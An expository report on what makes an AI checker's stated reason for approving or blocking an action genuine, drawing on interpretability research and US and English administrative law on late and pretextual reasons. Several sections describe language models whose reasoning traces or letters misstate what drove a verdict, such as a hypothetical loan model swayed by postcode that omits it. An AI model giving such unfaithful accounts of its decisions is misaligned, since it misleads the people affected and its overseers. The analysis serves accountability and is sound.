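# What counts as a genuine reason when an AI approves or blocks an action

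## How AI systems approve and block actions, and four meanings of "genuine reason"

Many organisations now let software decide whether a request goes through. A bank's system may refuse a loan, a benefits agency's may find a claimant ineligible, and a company's security system may stop a command before it runs. An AI checker is an AI system whose verdict approves or blocks an action or request, whether it comes from a person or another AI. Institutions use AI widely, and checkers are only part of that use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) states that US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026 and had marked 445 of them as high-impact.

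Most checkers can also give a stated reason, a few lines on why they approved or blocked the action. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate more of it, have made such reasons very easy to produce. Whether a stated reason deserves trust depends first on how the system reached its verdict.

### Four ways of reaching a verdict

The simplest arrangement is a fixed set of rules, with a language model to put the outcome into words. Cedar and Gatekeeper, two rule engines, admit or reject requests to software by such rules, and benefit agencies apply eligibility rules to food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar V (2026) observes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that decisions in these systems are exact, while a language model increasingly writes the explanation from the policy text and the request. Anyone who has the rules can therefore recompute the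 decision and check whether the explanation is faithful to the rule that fired and the facts that triggered it. Several rules may each bar the same request, however, so an explanation that names only one of them is true but incomplete.

A trained classifier returns only a score. Its developers train it on past cases and their outcomes, which sets its weights, and the operator picks a cut-off. Lenders score credit applicants this way. Some scoring models can be inspected. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of logistic regression, in which a formula with visible weights turns age, income and debts into a result. A large neural network has no formula that a person could follow, so its operator needs a second tool to explain it from outside. One such tool, LIME, fits a simpler model that imitates the complex one. Another, a counterfactual explainer,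 searches for a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result.

An explanation of a score can be faithful to the function that produces the score from the inputs. An engineer can probe that function by changing an input and scoring again, but the explaining tool only approximates it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) stresses how unstable the approximation is, since two almost identical applications can receive the same verdict and very different explanations. Such a tool may not meet the standard in US lending rules. The official commentary of the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, requires the reasons for a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

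In a third arrangement, one language model both makes the decision and explains it. It reads the request and the policy, returns "approve" or "block", and writes out why. A checker that vets a coding agent's commands can work this way. The policy is text in the prompt that the model may or may not apply, and nothing outside the model determines the decision. An explanation can therefore be faithful only to the computation inside the model, which no reader can follow unaided. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) contrasts this design with VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. In VERDICT, language models translate the trial's criteria and the patient's records into formal statements, and logic then derives eligibility. The system records the derivation and every assumption that the evidence did not establish, which gives the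 explanation something definite to be faithful to. But language models still do the initial translation, and a mistake there would carry through to the result even if every logical step were valid.

Finally, a person may sign what a model recommends. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes how Nevada's employment agency planned to do this for appeals over unemployment benefits. A Google tool uses the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and attaches an analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The agency hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency told The Nevada Independent that it had fixed these faults. The rollout was under way by March 2026, according to the Arab Times' *Nevada to use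 AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

A signed ruling has two processes behind it, the model's computation and the referee's thinking, and the written reason could be faithful to either. If the referee works through the file, the reason can be faithful to the referee's thinking. Pasquale worries that referees will instead rubber-stamp plausible rationales to raise their measured productivity, adding a signature but no reasoning of their own.

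### The reasoning trace

Many language models write out steps before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13) and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Writing the steps down often improves the answer. A language model produces text piece by piece and takes each piece back in as input, so it can use the 13 when it adds the lengths.

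A trace lists its steps before the answer, but that order doesn't prove that the model reached the answer through those steps. A model can have its answer from the start, from a memorised pattern or a hint in the prompt, and then generate steps that lead up to it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt. A model may copy that sum into its last step and conclude 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. In another example, a trace explains why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, so that step had little effect on the answer.

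The likely cause is that the model runs many computations in parallel, several of which may be enough for the answer, while the text is sequential and can follow at most one of them. Barez and colleagues concede that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models. They also report that on hard problems a model cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate results, so there the trace is part of the computation. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task. A checker's verdict, however, is often a single word that the model could have produced without any written working, and in such cases the trace need not show how the model reached it.

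The reader also doesn't always get the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the internal computation, the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can leave out hesitations and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The explanation on the screen may be edited further to make it clearer, to comply with policy or to persuade, and a refused applicant usually sees only this version.

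### Convincing reasons, producing reasons, justifying reasons

Computer scientists distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) helped establish these definitions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines plausibility for language models as coherence with human reasoning, and models trained on vast amounts of human prose are good at that. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that learns from explanations people wrote and then writes a justification for another model's decision. Its training rewards text that sounds right, whether or not the text reflects how the other model reached its decision.

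Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending along with its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Careful reading would not help the judge, because people who need an explanation can't see how the model works and can only rate how plausible the explanation is. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and their methods rest on different assumptions, so the conclusions can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that none will be perfectly faithful, and they propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

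Philosophers make a different distinction, between the reason that justifies an act and the reason that moved the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will reduce child obesity, but the government imposes it because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

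The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Explanation and justification* that people who are refused something want a reason that justifies the decision. A brain scan of a loan officer might show that a certain region was instrumental in refusing a loan, but that is "merely a cause", neither a good reason nor a bad one. Górski agrees, and adds that nobody asks a judge for a report of firing neurons. Yet Hadfield also wants the applicant to know that the decision did not depend on illegitimate factors such as race, which is a claim about causes. No justification can establish that claim until somebody has checked what produced the decision.

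*Follow the Norm* (2026) argues that a model's stated reason is evidence of its priorities even when it is composed after the decision, because accountability has always judged people by the explanations they offer, not by their hidden mental processes. The stated reason is some evidence, but a lender whose model produced only respectable reasons would pass an audit of those reasons whatever had determined the model's decisions. People confabulate too; Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, recalls experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly switched. Barez and colleagues answer that institutions can check a person's account against documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without such a check.

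### Four tests of a genuine reason

"Genuine" can mean that the reason was operative, meaning that the verdict could have been different without it. Testing this means changing only that consideration and running the decision again. If two rules are each enough for a refusal, removing one won't change the verdict, so the test has to remove both.

A genuine reason can mean one that the decision maker held at the time. American courts insist on this when they review government agencies. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's 2020 statement that review is limited to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". A reason that first appears later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. The problem is worse with a model, because asking it again later only produces new text. Evidence of the reason therefore has to date from the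 moment of the verdict.

A reason can be genuine in the sense of being adequate, meaning that the rules allow it and the verdict follows from it given the facts. Hadfield's lender may refuse a loan because it would be unprofitable, but not because of the applicant's race, gender or neighbourhood, or because the loan officer lost a poker game. A reason can be adequate whether or not anyone acted on it.

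A reason can also be one that the affected person can use, either to contest the decision or to find recourse, meaning a change within their power that would turn the denial into an approval. Górski points out that nobody can become younger, but an applicant might be able to cancel a credit card. Even a true reason may not help. Telling a family that it has too many assets for public housing is no use if owning a home would disqualify it anyway. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that an explanation computed afterwards by a separate tool can never support a real challenge, because it has no formal relationship to the original reasoning. That claim is too strong, since by Górski's account an applicant could argue in court from a tool's evidence of age discrimination.

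In this hypothetical example, the tests give different answers about the same loan refusal. A lender uses a language model to decide on personal loans. Its policy permits refusal when debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, when the credit history is shorter than a year, or when employment is insecure. The applicant's debt payments are 43 percent of her income, her credit history is nine months long, and her job contract is temporary. The model refuses her. The reasoning trace saved that day mentions the debt and the short history, but the letter mentions only the debt. When she complains, the lender's lawyer brings up the contract. An engineer then reruns the application, changing one fact at a time. The model still refuses when the debt is lower, but approves when the credit history is longer, the contract is permanent, or the postcode is different.

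| Reason | Operative | Held at the time | Adequate | Usable by the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | No | Yes | Yes | No; she pays them down and the model refuses again |
| Short credit history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely; she can only wait |
| Temporary contract | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if she can get a permanent one |
| Postcode | Yes | No | No | Yes, as grounds for a challenge |

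Of the four reasons, the one in the letter is the most presentable but does her the most harm. The postcode gives her the strongest case, but nobody at the lender knew about its role before the rerun. If the postcode had appeared in the trace, it would have met the timing test but still been a forbidden ground.

Górski argues that no single explanation can serve developers, auditors, analysts and clients, and the same is true of these tests. An engineer needs the operative reason in order to repair the right part of the system. A judge mostly asks whether the lender or agency held the reason when it decided and whether that reason is legally adequate. An auditor wants to know whether the recorded reasons made the difference across thousands of verdicts, which requires both the saved text and the reruns. The person refused needs something to act on or argue with. She also has a stake in what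 determined the model's verdict, but she cannot learn that from a letter and has to rely on someone with access to the system.

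## Holding the decision maker to the reason given at the time: the legal rules on after-the-fact and false reasons

An organisation that has refused someone can usually find another reason once she complains, as the lender's lawyer did by bringing up the temporary job contract. Since 1943, American courts have not let federal agencies defend a decision this way. The rule does not bind a private lender or a software company that runs an AI checker, so for most checkers the cases serve only as a model. They are still useful because judges have spent eighty years working out what to do when a decision may be right but the reason for it came late or was wrong.

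### The Chenery cases

The rule takes its name from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Under a 1935 law, the Federal Water Service Corporation, which controlled water, gas and electricity companies, needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval to reorganise. While the Commission was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which the fourth plan would have converted into more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission found that the managers had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest, while everyone else's preferred shares converted. Its stated reason was that principles of fairness set by the courts barred people in a position of trust from trading like this.

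The justices read the court decisions that the Commission had relied on and found no such principle in them. The Commission's lawyers now had a better argument. They told the Court that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission's long experience justified a strict rule against trading during one. The Court agreed that the Commission had the power to make that judgement, but found that the Commission had not done so in this case. The Court therefore had to judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

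Appeal courts treat lower courts more leniently than they treat agencies. They will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because they can supply the right legal ground themselves and sending the case back would waste time. But they cannot supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make, and the Supreme Court put an agency's policy judgement in the same class. Congress had given the Commission the job of deciding what was fair to investors, so a court that supplied the missing judgement would be doing the Commission's work. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Court also treats agencies more strictly than Congress, since it regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

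The case went back to the Commission, which in 1945 reached the same result for different reasons. It said that managers of such a company can influence the share price through their decisions on accounts and dividends, and that during a reorganisation they also draft the plan and hear early what the regulator thinks of it. Nobody could prove afterwards that their trading had done no harm, so the Commission saw no point in asking whether they had intended harm. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this order by five votes to two. It also restated the rule and added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them. A checker that gives only "violates policy" as its reason would fail this requirement even if it gave that reason at the time of the decision.

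Justice Jackson dissented sharply, writing that the order and the evidence were the same and no law had changed. He objected that the majority had deferred five times to the Commission's experience with a problem that, by the majority's own account, the Commission had never met before. Justice Black had predicted something similar in 1943, when he complained that the Court was sending the case back only to have the Commission use more words.

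The managers won in 1943 but gained nothing by it. Over the next four years, the Commission did replace its mistaken claim that the courts had already settled the matter with a reasoned policy judgement that a court could examine. The benefit was limited because, as Jackson noted, the Commission declined to turn its reasoning into a general rule that other managers could follow.

### Late reasons from lawyers and from officials

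The next important case began in Nebraska in 1956, when the Teamsters union was trying to organise a group of small trucking companies. Under pressure from the union, many large carriers stopped exchanging freight with the small ones. Twelve of the small companies then set up their own carrier and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission for permission to run trucks across state lines. The Commission granted part of the request. Several parties had urged it to order the large carriers to resume service instead, which it had the power to do, but it replied only that the existence of other remedies did not change the situation.

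In *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc., et al. v. United States et al* (1962), the Commission's lawyers argued before the Supreme Court that an order to resume service would not have worked. The Court answered that the Commission had never found this, and that courts may not accept the "post hoc rationalizations" of lawyers on appeal. It added that the evidence pointed the other way. Some large carriers had kept up normal service despite the boycott, and the Commission itself had called the others' fear of union reprisals greatly exaggerated. The lawyers were defending the agency with a theory that its own findings contradicted. This is a general danger with after-the-fact reasons, because the person who writes one knows which result it has to support and may pay little attention to what the decision maker believed.

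In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) applied the same rule to sworn statements that the government had prepared for a lawsuit. Federal law allowed highway money for a route through a public park only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved an expressway through a park in Memphis without explaining why the road couldn't go around it. After local people and conservation groups sued, the government claimed in affidavits that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it.

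Marshall, writing for the Court, held that no law obliged the Secretary to make formal findings. He also held that the lower courts should not have relied on the affidavits and had to review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. If the record didn't show his reasons, the trial judge could ask for an explanation and even make the officials testify. The Secretary might also write findings at that stage, but these would be after-the-fact reasons to some extent, so the judge should view them critically.

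A late reason can therefore still have some value. If the decision maker gave no reason at the time, a court may have nothing better, and it can consider the late reason but give it less weight. But if an official recorded findings when deciding, courts will not question him about how he reached his decision without strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. This protection, which the Secretary had lost, gives agencies a good practical motive to write their reasons down early.

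### Explaining an old decision or making a new one

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and allowed them to work. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, gave as her main reason that the programme was unlawful. A trial judge found this inadequate and gave the department 90 days to reissue the decision with a fuller explanation. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, chose to keep the original decision rather than issue a new one. According to FindLaw's summary of the case, she defended it by repeating the claim of illegality and adding several new justifications.

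In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons Nielsen gave for ending DACA. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department could either explain Duke's original reason more fully or make a new decision on any lawful grounds, following the procedures for one. Nielsen had defended Duke's decision instead of making a new one, so the Court considered only Duke's reason. The Court found that reason inadequate because Duke had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme.

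Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court. Because a cabinet secretary has the authority to speak for her department, he saw little sense in ignoring her explanation. The majority replied that a changing justification does the same harm whoever offers it. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, also defends the majority's refusal to consider the secretary's explanation, but he was not neutral, since he co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers.

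Kavanaugh has a point about authority, since Nielsen could have ended the programme herself that day. But she would then have had to weigh the consequences again and answer for the result as her own decision. She avoided that by adding reasons to Duke's memo. The distinction also had practical effects, as the administration left office in January 2021 without completing a second rescission.

This scheme fits language models well. A person who elaborates on a decision can at least try to remember making it, whereas a model asked again a week later only produces new text. The operator may find that text useful, but should date it to the day the model produced it and treat it as a new decision on the old case.

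### When the bad reason made no difference

Sending a case back to an agency seems pointless if the agency is bound to reach the same result. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", meaning they should overlook harmless mistakes. The *Chenery* rule is in tension with this requirement because it forbids judges to guess what an agency would have done with better reasons.

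In *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), a banking regulator had removed a Michigan bank's chief executive and barred him from the industry. The appeal court found that the regulator had misread the law on what harm he had to have caused to be sanctioned, but upheld the sanctions because it thought the evidence was sufficient. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, sending the case back because the choice of sanction belonged to the regulator. The Court mentioned an exception for when the law would have required the agency to take the same action whatever its reasoning.

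In a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, another appeal court took *Calcutt* to mean that a mistake is harmless only when the agency had no choice. The Food and Drug Administration had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping the products away from children were important, and had then refused applications without evaluating those plans. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the lower court had read *Calcutt* too broadly, and told it to reconsider the question. An agency's error can be harmless even where the agency had discretion, if the error clearly had no bearing on the decision. The justices acknowledged the tension with *Chenery* and did not settle exactly which errors count as harmless.

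A judge who asks whether an error was harmless is asking whether the faulty reason affected the decision. Judges hesitate to answer partly because they can only speculate about what another body would have decided, whereas an engineer can rerun an AI checker without the faulty reason. The result applies only to the model, instructions and data that produced the original verdict, but it is better evidence than any court had in *Calcutt*.

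### Late reasons in English law

English judges are similarly suspicious of reasons given after the fact, but they apply that suspicion more flexibly. In the leading case, *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family who had left Greece asked the council for housing as homeless people. In its letter refusing them, the council said it did not believe their account of harassment there. After they went to court, the housing officer swore that his real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed where they were in Greece, even if their account was true.

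The Court of Appeal would not let the council switch grounds and quashed the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison accepted that a court may admit later evidence to clarify the reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, for instance where a typist has left out some words, but he said it should be very cautious about going further. The officer's statement contradicted the letter, and the family had relied on the letter in bringing their case.

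In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton said that a judge considering a late reason should ask whether it is consistent with the original one and whether it was really the reason of the whole committee. The judge should also consider the delay, the circumstances in which the new reason was given and, above all, the risk that somebody composed it afterwards to support the decision. An American court would more often exclude the new reason without asking whether it was sincere. The English approach can save an honest decision that was badly explained in a letter, but the parties may then have to argue over what the officials were thinking.

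Since 2015, a statute has also required English courts to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. There is an exception for matters of exceptional public interest. Judges must therefore sometimes make the prediction that *Chenery* was meant to spare American judges. Neither country treats the date of a reason as conclusive. A saved copy of what the decision maker wrote at the time would help courts in both countries compare the late reason with the early one.

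### False reasons and the official's mind

A reason given at the time of the decision can also be false. Lawyers call a stated reason a pretext when it hides the reason the decision maker acted on. To show pretext, a challenger has to look behind the stated reason, which the Supreme Court made very difficult in *United States v. Morgan* (1941).

The *Morgan* litigation was about the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he reached his decision, including how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court held that he should never have had to answer. It reasoned that a judge cannot be questioned this way and that an administrative decision deserves equal respect. Thirty years later, in *Overton Park*, the Court stated the exception for bad faith and the different rule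 for officials who leave no findings.

The exception finally mattered in the Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying that the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from households with non-citizens by 5.1 percent, and preferred to use existing government records. But the Court found that Ross had considered this evidence and made a reasonable choice, and that his stated reason was adequate on its face.

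But the internal documents showed that Ross had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, and none from that period mentioned voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked whether Ross could act without one. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and it then sent a letter that drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

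By five votes to four, the justices concluded that the voting-rights explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the matter back. It was the only explanation Ross gave, and the evidence as a whole did not fit it. The Court accepted that an official may start with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find support for it. It also said that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official had other, unstated reasons, including political ones. The Court added that it was not holding the citizenship question itself unlawful. President Trump at first insisted that the census would include the question but reversed course within weeks, as The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (2019) recounts.

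Justice Thomas, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared endless litigation, because opponents can allege bad motives in almost any important decision. He also argued that a court could find pretext only if the stated reason had played no part in the decision, and that records almost never contain proof of that.

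He was probably right about how rare such proof is. The challengers had more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which reached the record only after a supplementary memo from Ross showed that his first account was incomplete. Without those pages the voting-rights explanation would very likely have survived. American courts thus check what an agency said and when it said it, but in ordinary review they seldom find out what caused the decision. (Claims of intentional discrimination under the constitution are different, because there the motive is part of the wrong.)

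The gap is larger for a language model. A respectable reason written at the moment of the verdict would satisfy *Chenery* even if the postcode had tipped the result, as it did in the loan example. There will also be no email from a policy director to a colleague about looking for a rationale, as there was in the census case. But the grounds for not examining the decision maker's mind are weak here. *Morgan* rests on respect for officials, and the census opinion on the reluctance of one branch of government to intrude on another. Neither applies to software. The operator may have trade secrets to protect and tests to pay for, but these concerns justify only limits on how the model is examined.

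### What the rule is for, and the case against it

In *Regents*, Roberts defended the rule on practical grounds. People can respond to a decision only if they learn the reasons for it in time. The public can be more confident that a reason is real if it was given before the lawsuit. And nobody can argue properly against a justification that keeps changing, especially someone who has already paid to contest an earlier one.

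Stack defends the rule on constitutional grounds. Congress may give an agency power on the understanding that the agency will use its own judgement within the limits of the statute, and an express statement of grounds lets a court tell that it has. The rule also makes the officials who hold the power responsible for justifying its use, instead of leaving that to lawyers afterwards. Eidelson's *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021) makes a more political argument. By calling DACA illegal, the administration could end a popular programme while telling voters that it had no choice. When the Court held the administration to that reason, the administration had to defend the legal claim or admit to a policy choice and take the blame.

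Critics reply that the rule imposes a heavy burden and often has no real benefit. Judge Henry Friendly, in *Chenery Revisited* (1969), found that courts had applied it unevenly, and doubted that every flaw in an agency's reasoning justified sending the decision back. Nicholas Bagley, in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), argued that courts set decisions aside too automatically, without asking whether the error hurt anyone. An agency that must start again may lose years, while people who would have benefited from the decision wait. The critics' best example is the second *Chenery* case, in which the Commission had issued the same order again.

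It is not typical, though. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed up cases that federal appeal courts had returned to agencies, and reported in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of them. Some of those changes may owe more to new officials or new facts than to the duty to think again. Still, the 40 percent rate suggests that agencies do more than reword their orders. An agency may also be unable to justify its decision in time, as happened with the census question. Ross was formally free to try again with a better explanation, but the forms had to go to the printer and he had no convincing explanation ready.

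Justice Black warned in 1943 that if courts insist on detailed findings, agencies will sink into a "quagmire of minutiae". An agency that expects a lawsuit does have a strong incentive to write at length and list as many alternative grounds as it can. People have to put effort into this, which limits the practice and gives the reasons some value as evidence, because somebody had to work through them before the decision was issued. A language model removes that limit because it can generate reasons with little effort. An operator could instruct a checker to attach every permissible ground to every refusal at the moment of the verdict, so that no later reason would ever be needed. The checker would then satisfy the timing rule, but the rule would achieve very little. One remedy is to require the checker to identify the grounds it relied on, briefly enough that a reviewer can test each one.

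### People misreport their reasons too

Human officials do not reliably give their true reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

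Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, so they report a cause that would normally make sense. In several of their experiments, outsiders who guessed at the reasons gave much the same answers as the people who had made the choice. In this report's terms, the shoppers' reasons were plausible but not faithful.

The experiments on secretly switched choices, mentioned earlier with Wang's paper, began with Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they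 explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

The choices in these experiments were trivial, and an official who has spent a week on a file may know more about her reasons than a shopper knows about why he chose a pair of stockings. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80 percent of the switches. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts much more accurately while working on a task than when they explain themselves later. That gives some support to the law's preference for early reasons, although the shoppers gave their reasons within moments and were still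 wrong.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues conclude from the record of human decision-making that critics apply a double standard. Society accepts a judge's or an official's reasons in ordinary terms of belief and purpose, without asking for the mechanism behind them, and Zerilli and his colleagues think an AI system should have to offer roughly the same. An agency that must prove the cause of every automated verdict but of no human one may keep a slower and more biased human process because the law requires less of it.

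Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. The legal cases suggest why checking an action might be one of them. Ross had colleagues whose emails revealed that his stated reason was not the real one. An official who signs a false reason risks her job and may have to testify about it, while a model faces neither consequence. A model's flaws can also affect more decisions. A hundred loan officers will have different blind spots, and a refused applicant can try another branch, but a single model that gives weight to postcodes does so in every application it assesses.

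Nobody can rerun an official's decision with one fact changed, so courts rely on the reason she gave, when she gave it and what the file contains. They accept that standard because they have nothing better, and they relaxed it in the census case as soon as better evidence appeared. A lender, however, can rerun its model with a different postcode in an afternoon. If it chooses not to, it has little claim to the allowances that courts make for human memory.

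## Deciding which verdicts need a reason, and how full it must be

The rules on late and false reasons matter only where somebody owed a reason. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, points out that no general legal duty makes Congress, American courts, juries or, for the most part, the President explain their decisions. Federal agencies do have such a duty, and courts strike down their decisions for inadequate reasoning more often than for anything else. Some statutes also require reasons from private lenders and online platforms. The duty falls on the organisation that runs an AI checker, so one operator may owe a refused person a detailed letter while another using the same software owes her nothing.

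### What public bodies have to explain

Under the general American rule, 5 U.S.C. 555(e), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written request in a proceeding must promptly give notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory.

A brief statement still has to contain a reason. In *Tourus Records v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2001), the agency had seized a company's cash, and the company asked to contest the seizure without posting a bond, which it said it could not afford. The agency refused, saying the company had not adequately supported its claim of poverty. A federal appeals court called that a conclusion without any reasoning, but upheld the refusal because officials had explained their reasoning in internal memos at the time. A checker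 that returns only "insufficient evidence" also gives a conclusion without reasoning, and its operator may have no memo that explains it.

A court may also ask whether the reasoning was sound. The usual standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US government had told carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts in future models. By 1981 the road safety agency expected nearly all carmakers to choose belts that drivers could easily detach. The agency doubted these belts would do much good, so it dropped the whole requirement, and the insurer State Farm sued. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five of the nine justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly.

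Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, quote the positive side of the duty, which is to "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation". *State Farm* lists four ways to fail. An agency acts arbitrarily if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or
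- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

A reviewer can often catch the last three by comparing a checker's reason with the file. The first is harder to catch because a model that gave weight to a postcode can write a reason that doesn't mention it.

Cary Coglianese applies the standard to language models in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. When asked, ChatGPT recommended lowering the US limit on ozone in the air from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. An agency could not lawfully base a rule on that answer alone. It would need a record showing that officials had examined the health evidence and compared the alternatives.

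His other example is closer to a checker. Staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked a language model which contracts in the veterans' health system were not "directly supporting patient care", and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model had only the contracts' wording and did not account for what hospitals would lose. It apparently picked out contracts for critical safety equipment, a clear case of ignoring an important aspect of the problem. Coglianese accepts, however, that an agency may rely on a tool it has validated, especially for specific, often-repeated tasks. Most checkers do work of that kind, so a good accuracy record could justify using one, though it would not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

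English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges add one where fairness demands it. In *ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had set their minimum terms. Much of their lives depended on the decision, and they could not challenge it without knowing the reasons. Soon afterwards, in *ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, a court held that a funding council did not have to explain a low research rating, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. Where the duty exists, the reasons can be short, but under *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) they must show how the decision maker resolved the main points in dispute. This approach is flexible, but a person may have to sue to find out whether she was owed a reason.

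Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is worded more broadly. It includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions", and does not limit this to refusals. But it binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies, so it does not require reasons from a bank or, by itself, from a town council.

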